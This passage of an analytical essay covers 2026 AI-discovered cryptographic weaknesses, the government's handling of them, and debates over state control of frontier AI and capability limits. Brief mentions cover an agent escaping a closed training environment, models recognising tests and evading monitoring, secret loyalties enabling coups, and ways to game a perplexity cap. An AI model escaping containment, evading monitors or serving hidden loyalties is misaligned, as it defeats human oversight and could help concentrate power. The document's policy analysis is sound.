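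### RSA-2048 and the post-quantum standards

No official has publicly said whether the findings affect RSA-2048, the 2,048-bit version of RSA that online finance uses. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that they do not break it. The NSA's guidance allows RSA with a longer, 3,072-bit key as a stopgap, which is consistent with that report but does not confirm it. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve systems are affected. His advice is a precaution and not evidence that either is broken. Outside experts have guessed that the weakness lies in common elliptic curves, but neither the companies nor the agencies have confirmed this.

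The evidence on the post-quantum standards is more reassuring. Anthropic and OpenAI said that their undisclosed findings do not affect these standards, and the NSA still tells operators to adopt them. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. However, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a critical account by a security and privacy expert, notes that NIST seemed to be discussing only the published lattice research.

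### Who learned what, and when

In December the privileged tier consisted of people who knew which cryptography was weak, not people who could use a stronger model. Anthropic handled its lattice results and its other findings very differently:

| | Lattice results | Undisclosed findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What they affect | Future security of the new standards | Some cryptography now in use |
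| US government | Told before publication | Told "promptly", on an unknown date |
| Allied governments | No known early notice | Britain learned from its US partner through classified channels |
| Outside cryptographers | Several had the results two weeks early | Some know, but apparently under an obligation of secrecy |
| Other companies | No known early notice | Cloudflare, and perhaps others, briefed before or around the NSA's call |
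| Public | Full results on 30 November | Existence on 2 December, but no algorithms or methods |

Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Prince as saying that Cloudflare was "briefed on something", but not by whom. Whitehouse would not say who had made the discovery and referred questions about its secrecy to the NSA. Britain had early access to American models for testing, but its cyber agency depended on Washington to learn of this finding. Other allies may not have heard of it before the public did.

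Secrecy made the warnings harder to interpret, and an operator who does not know which algorithm is weak cannot decide which system to fix first. The price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply that week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the statements of 5 December as an attempt to calm people after a confusing series of warnings. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade could take important systems offline.

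### What a company gains

A company with such a finding can prepare before the public knows. Anthropic and OpenAI could start planning early, and they now aim to move their own systems to the new cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned. Other companies that heard early could also start then, while most organisations started on 2 December. A trader could also have profited from advance knowledge, since cybersecurity shares rose as cryptocurrencies fell, but there is no public evidence that anyone traded on it.

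The finding is much harder to sell to the government. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers of information cannot judge its value until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. A company can withdraw a hosted model in a dispute, but it cannot take back a mathematical result once the NSA has learned it. Two companies were also making such discoveries, so if both found the same weakness, a government refused by one could have learned it from the other. In the earlier bargaining formula, a_G would then be close to v, leaving almost nothing to bargain over.

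Anthropic's lasting advantage is that it may also make the next discovery. The NSA therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even though the Pentagon, its parent department, still bars Anthropic's products as a supply-chain risk. That gives Anthropic some goodwill but not much leverage over the designation. It could hardly threaten to withhold a warning about a national security threat, because doing so would seem to confirm that Anthropic is a supply-chain risk and would leave its own customers exposed.

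### What a state loses

The NSA apparently already knew the technique IBM found in 1974, so it lost nothing by hearing about it from a company, and could ask for silence knowing roughly how far ahead it was. Nobody outside government knows whether the NSA already knew of the 2026 weaknesses. If it didn't, American secrets may have been at risk from any foreign agency that found them first. If the NSA was already using the weaknesses to read other countries' messages, it will lose intelligence as its targets respond to the public warning by changing their encryption.

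In either case the state has lost some control over timing. A government that makes a discovery can decide when to act on it and how many people to tell. When a company makes the discovery, its employees already know, competitors may be close behind, and the company has customers to protect. The state also learns only what the company chooses to report. The CIRG panel asked AI companies to share which systems they had failed to break and how hard they had tried, because a failed attack is evidence that a system is sound.

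Learning of a finding from a supplier has one advantage over buying an unreleased model, because the government's own mathematicians can check a proof. Whitehouse could, without naming the algorithm, say publicly that the discovery was valid.

### The process for software flaws

The US government already has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a security flaw, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. An agency that finds a software flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five working days to say whether the flaw matters to them and whether they agree with the submitting agency's recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. A board drawn from about ten departments and agencies settles disagreements, by vote if necessary. It considers how widely people use the product, how likely others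 are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw would be for intelligence. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year.

The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but a single undisclosed flaw can do great harm. The agency reportedly kept one in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, and warned Microsoft only after learning that hackers had stolen its tools. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, but two months later criminals used the flaw in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

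The charter lets the board disclose a flaw only in part, such as by telling people how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, or by informing allied governments at a classified level. The government did both in December but has not said whether it used the charter's process.

The process does not fit the December findings well because it is meant for secrets the government holds, whereas the companies held these findings and could have published them. Under the charter, agreements with private partners, such as non-disclosure agreements, may also restrict what the government can reveal, so a company could influence the decision through a contract. A software maker can usually patch a flaw in weeks, but a weakness in the mathematics has no single maker to warn, and replacing an algorithm everywhere takes years. New encryption also cannot protect messages that spies have already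 stored.

The chance that someone else will find the weakness matters most. The RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 6% of a typical stock of secret software flaws within a year. The rate for this kind of weakness could be much higher, because two of the companies made such discoveries within months, although they did not say whether they found the same weaknesses. The risk of rediscovery is a reason to warn people quickly, and it weakens the case for secrecy each month, but it does not mean the companies should publish their methods before important systems have changed.

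### The "first look" proposal

The NSA may want a more formal role in future discoveries. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes proposals to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and to give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. The sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. The NSA has pushed back on the reports and said it is not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

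If the reports are accurate, the agency stopped three competitors with a request, but it had no such success with academics. In 1981 a study group recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publishing, but this review never became compulsory and public research kept growing. Three companies are easier to persuade than hundreds of professors, especially after the export directive that shut down Fable 5 in June.

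China has made a similar arrangement compulsory for software. Since 2021 companies have had to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days. The state could use this early knowledge for defence or attack, and foreign customers cannot tell which. Allies might reasonably have the same worry about the United States getting a first look, particularly since documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 fuelled suspicion that the NSA had planted a back door in a NIST standard.

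Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. A short pause to protect the most exposed systems could still be worthwhile, but a permanent one would make Americans less likely to find the next weakness first.

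Compulsory clearances would also favour the largest AI companies, because a new competitor could hardly withstand a wait as long as Anthropic's for its facility clearance. AI companies employ foreign cryptographers, and one Reuters source said that some of them could be forbidden to read their own work if the government classified it.

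## Competing views on who should hold the strongest AI

If the NSA saw cryptographic discoveries first, it would have some control over what AI companies research, as well as over who their customers are. Writers on AI governance disagree about how much control the state should have. Some expect the government to run the most advanced AI project itself. Others want several companies to keep competing, partly so that no president or chief executive has sole use of the strongest AI. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed that the developers agree on limits among themselves.

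### A government project

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would take over AI development. He thought it plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A company could then run a huge number of automated researchers, which might make a decade's progress in a year. He expected this to lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and thought a country that had it could defeat one that did not. He also thought the companies' security was too weak to keep out Chinese spies. For these reasons, he did not believe Washington would leave the technology to a start-up.

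*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes one prediction that it was "inevitable" that the government would stop private companies from working on the strongest AI systems and instead spend trillions of dollars on its own project, starting perhaps in 2027 or 2028.

Winter and Bullock doubt Aschenbrenner's dates and his certainty. They mainly reply that a government that waits for an emergency will have to throw together "the most complex public project in human history at the last minute". They want it to start preparing now by requiring reports from developers, protecting whistleblowers and hiring people who can test models. These steps would help if Aschenbrenner is right, but they would also help people who want to avoid a government project, because officials with other options would be less likely to seize control in a panic. However, an agency with expert staff and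 broad legal powers would also make a takeover easier for a president who wanted one.

Another objection to nationalising AI companies is the cost. Belfield (2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*) argues that buying them at market price would cost trillions of dollars, while taking them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition. The US government has also had little experience of large nationalisations for decades. The price has since risen, to almost a trillion dollars for Anthropic alone. Belfield adds that the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, mainly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' and gives it less power to direct a company's work.

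### Control without ownership

In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis forecast a "soft nationalization", in which the US government would gradually gain control over the AI companies through regulation, contracts and oversight, without buying or seizing them. The events of 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. The government excluded Anthropic from defence work, used export rules to shut down Fable 5 and approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies still own their models, keep the profits and mostly choose their own research.

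The dates Aschenbrenner predicted have not arrived, so he could still be right. But officials have found they can get early testing, stricter filters and a say in which customers get access without paying for them, which gives them less reason to spend trillions on ownership.

These measures do much less about the danger that worried Aschenbrenner most. If automated researchers inside a company produced superintelligence, they would do so before the company released anything, and most of the government's controls so far apply to release and sale. Officials have come closest to directing a company's research when the NSA reportedly requested a pause in cryptography research.

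### Public shares in AI companies

A government can also become a part-owner. OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in July 2026. The US government had set a precedent in August 2025, when it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in return for grants it had already promised. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. A stake on those terms would give the public a share of an AI company's gains but little control over its models.

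OpenAI had already proposed a wider version in a policy paper that April. The paper suggested a national Public Wealth Fund to give every American a direct financial stake, Brave New Coin reported. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2026) that the paper's ideas on auditing and incident reporting were good. He also pointed to OpenAI executives' role in Leading the Future, a political committee that lobbies for rules the industry likes.

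A stake in one company would give the government a conflict of interest, since it also reviews that company's competitors. If it owned 10% of OpenAI, and a 30-day hold on a Google model moved $500 million of profit to OpenAI, the government's share would be $50 million. That is too little to affect a federal budget, but officials who had championed the investment might care a lot about its success. A fund that held shares in every developer would have no reason to favour one, although it would still profit when regulators let the whole industry release models faster.

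### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, examines whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It compares how one project and several would affect security, concentration of power and races to build AGI.

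A single project would have no Western competitors to race against. But governments could slow a race by regulating several developers, and competition sometimes makes AI safer because it gives companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems. For example, Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards.

The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power might give the United States a longer lead, which it could use to slow down when the technology became most dangerous. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large government programme would probably be more bureaucratic. Politicians who had justified the merger as necessary to beat China would also find it hard to call a pause.

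A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could get the government's best protection. It would also attract more serious attacks, because a thief could get everything by breaking into one place. Forethought thinks the government could protect several projects well enough.

One argument against having a single frontier AI project is that it would concentrate power. When there are several developers, a company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to the others. A single project would not face that pressure, and few outsiders would have the skill to notice if something was wrong. It would also be closer to the government, since a president can supervise one project much more closely than five. Its founders could promise to sell access widely and accept oversight, but they could later drop those promises without going out of business.

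Forethought concludes that merging AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, though it is very uncertain. The conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the risk of people losing control of AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher could reasonably prefer one project. For example, if five developers each had an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 14%, so a single project would be safer unless its own chance was higher than that. In reality, the chances are not independent, because developers copy each other's methods and learn from each other's accidents.

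Some proposals are compromises between one project and several. In one, a central body would only train and test the base models, and would give private companies versions slightly behind its best to adapt and sell. In another, the leading developer would have to sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the "effective compute" of its best one. Effective compute accounts for better training methods as well as computing power.

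At recent rates, bigger budgets and better methods together raise effective compute about tenfold a year (3.5 × 2.8). The rule's tenfold gap would therefore give the leader quite a long lead of about a year, or somewhat less because chips also get cheaper. Open-weight models were already closer than that in 2026, so the rule would have added little that year. It would matter if one developer pulled far ahead and open-weight models stopped keeping up.

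### A partnership with allies

Belfield proposes a different kind of joint project, a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading companies. He argues that building frontier models will eventually cost more than almost any company can afford, which leaves three ways to do it. He ranks them on seven qualities, with 1 as the best:

| Quality | Private companies | One national government | US-led allied partnership |
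| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

One author argues that a project accountable to several governments is less likely to make a reckless decision in secret. He thinks other countries would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because American leaders could hardly plan one without their partners noticing. He also expects allies to bring money and essential equipment, such as the Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories that make the best chips.

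Belfield's model for an AI partnership is the F-35 programme, which sorted partner countries into three tiers by how much they contributed. The tiers affected how much technology each country received and how early it got the aircraft. He expects the United States to make the final decisions in an AI partnership too. Allies could object, and could leave if they were unhappy.

The strongest objection is to the later stages of his own plan. If the partnership went well, it could absorb the remaining private and national frontier projects, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to it. The West would then have a single project, with the dangers that Forethought describes. Allies would also lose most of their bargaining power, because a country that left would have no chips and no other seller of frontier models. In the earlier three-way example, an ally that lost most of its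 alternative gave up 70 instead of 43.

Belfield himself notes that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but the United States denied them access to the weapon after the war. An ally joining an AI partnership would therefore be wise to ask for its own stored copy of the model weights at the start, while the United States still needs its money and equipment.

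### How sole access could help a few people seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), treat exclusive access to the strongest AI as a danger in itself. People who seize power have always needed many soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some may refuse. If AI could do these jobs, a leader would need far fewer people, and their refusal would no longer be much of a check.

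The report identifies three dangers. AI systems might be built to obey one person, such as a president or chief executive, instead of an institution and its rules. They might have loyalties hidden from their users. Or a small group might have capabilities that nobody else can match.

The third danger could develop in a company or a government. A few people gain control of an AI system much stronger than any other. They then set many copies to work on hacking, planning, propaganda or weapons design, and perhaps on building a still stronger system, which extends their lead. Their opponents have no comparable AI to help them detect or resist the plan. A company executive would still need to get hold of physical force, but a head of state already commands an army and might only need to replace the soldiers and officials who would have refused an illegal order.

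Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a related scenario in which the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next in the world. The project might share its power by publishing the model or giving it to elected leaders, but this "would be the project's choice". The likelihood of this scenario depends largely on how fast AI improves.

In 2026 nobody had a lead long enough for this, since competitors came close to matching even Anthropic's restricted Mythos models within months. But if automated research made progress ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner expected, 30 days of sole access would equal about ten months of progress at today's pace. That is longer than the current gap between open and closed models, so an arrangement that is fairly harmless now could become dangerous without any change in its rules.

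Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to share strong capabilities among several independent groups, so that no small group has them alone. They also want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders check for secret loyalties. Training models to refuse would be a useful safeguard because it replaces some of the protection that comes from soldiers' ability to disobey orders. But it would probably run into the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic, that a supplier should not decide what the military's tools will do. Congress could address that objection by writing the refusal into law, so that the supplier would only be following the same rule as the department.

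### Whether a privileged government tier lowers the risk

Government access makes a coup by a company's leaders harder. Officials who have tested a model know roughly what it can do, so they would be less likely to be surprised. If they can also use it, the company no longer has sole access. Testing is a weaker check on secret loyalties. CAISI's published work mainly covers risks such as cyberattacks, and a model could pass those tests while quietly favouring its maker.

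The same access could make a coup by the government's own leaders easier. The officials who decide which models Executive Order 14409 covers all answer to the president, and so does the Super Intelligence Force. Congress and the courts have no role in the process, so the American arrangement checks the companies but hardly checks the executive branch.

Whether early access raises or lowers the overall risk depends a good deal on how officials use it. If they only test a model for a few weeks before it goes on sale, they learn a lot and gain little power, particularly while several companies sell comparable models. If security agencies can use the strongest model for months before anyone outside the executive branch, the public has to trust the president more than it did when only the company had the model, since a company at least faces courts, regulators and competitors.

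Congress could reduce the second risk without giving up the benefits of testing by giving its own auditors at GAO the same early access as the NSA and requiring agencies to record how they use a model before its release. *AI-Enabled Coups* also favours giving access to the institutions that are supposed to restrain a leader. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further and prefers that an independent body, rather than the developer, certify each system's access tier against published tests, because nobody verifies tiers assigned by developers, and legal thresholds are slow and crude.

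### The limits that OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, but that people must still decide how capable these systems become.

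Supporters of shared rules say that careful developers need them because caution puts those developers at a competitive disadvantage. In September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. Lower values are better. A model that typically gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

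Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested the measure earlier in November. In a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes on the forum LessWrong, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and current methods of checking models to work less well. Developers would therefore stop at a first limit until they had, for example, a replacement for the programs that now monitor a model's written reasoning.

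### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which he published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He wants to prevent AI from repeatedly improving itself without human oversight, but he thinks loss alone would make a poor limit.

His first reason is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for doing them well, which can greatly improve it without changing the loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored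 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

Kaplan also thinks that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) make the same objection in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They note that a model could be very capable without ever using the letter Z, yet score badly on ordinary text, which contains it. They work for the AI Futures Project, which favours slowing AI down, and still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing.

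Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to cause unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's general ability, its skill at evading monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

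### Whom the limits would favour

The choice of measure could favour one company over another. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. For example, two models that predict a passage equally well might each have a total loss of 70. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.50, and the second would seem far past a limit of 0.68. Developers could avoid this by comparing total loss on the same passage, but someone would have to insist on it. OpenAI and Anthropic each have an interest in the outcome, so it helps Kaplan's case that Larsen and his colleagues, who do not sell models, share one of his objections.

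A common limit would be less likely than a 30-day hold to protect the leaders. Companies behind the frontier could keep improving until they reached the limit, while the leaders waited for better safeguards. Newcomers would face no extra cost before that point. Beyond it, they would be at risk if the leaders also wrote the safety test for going further and based it on methods that only a very large company could afford.

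The limit would even more strongly favour companies that refused to join. If the American companies stopped and Moonshot kept up its pace, Moonshot would catch up on general ability in about three months, although it might slow down with fewer new American models to learn from. A pause of a few months may therefore be possible without China, but a longer one would need its agreement.

Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A government would probably have to check compliance and set the penalties. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, and Winter and Bullock want legal protection even for companies that only share safety information. Kaplan describes limits that each developer would adopt on its own. These may be easier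 to defend in court but would also be easier to abandon.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reported that Altman and Pachocki have also called for an international body that could slow development.

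Any fixed number would also need regular revision. Winter and Bullock cite a 2024 California bill, later vetoed, that would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model behind one of the strongest systems of the time. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definitions, supervised by Congress and the White House. To enforce a limit on the strongest models, the agency would need access to developers' unreleased systems, and its decisions would be worth billions of dollars to the companies it supervised.
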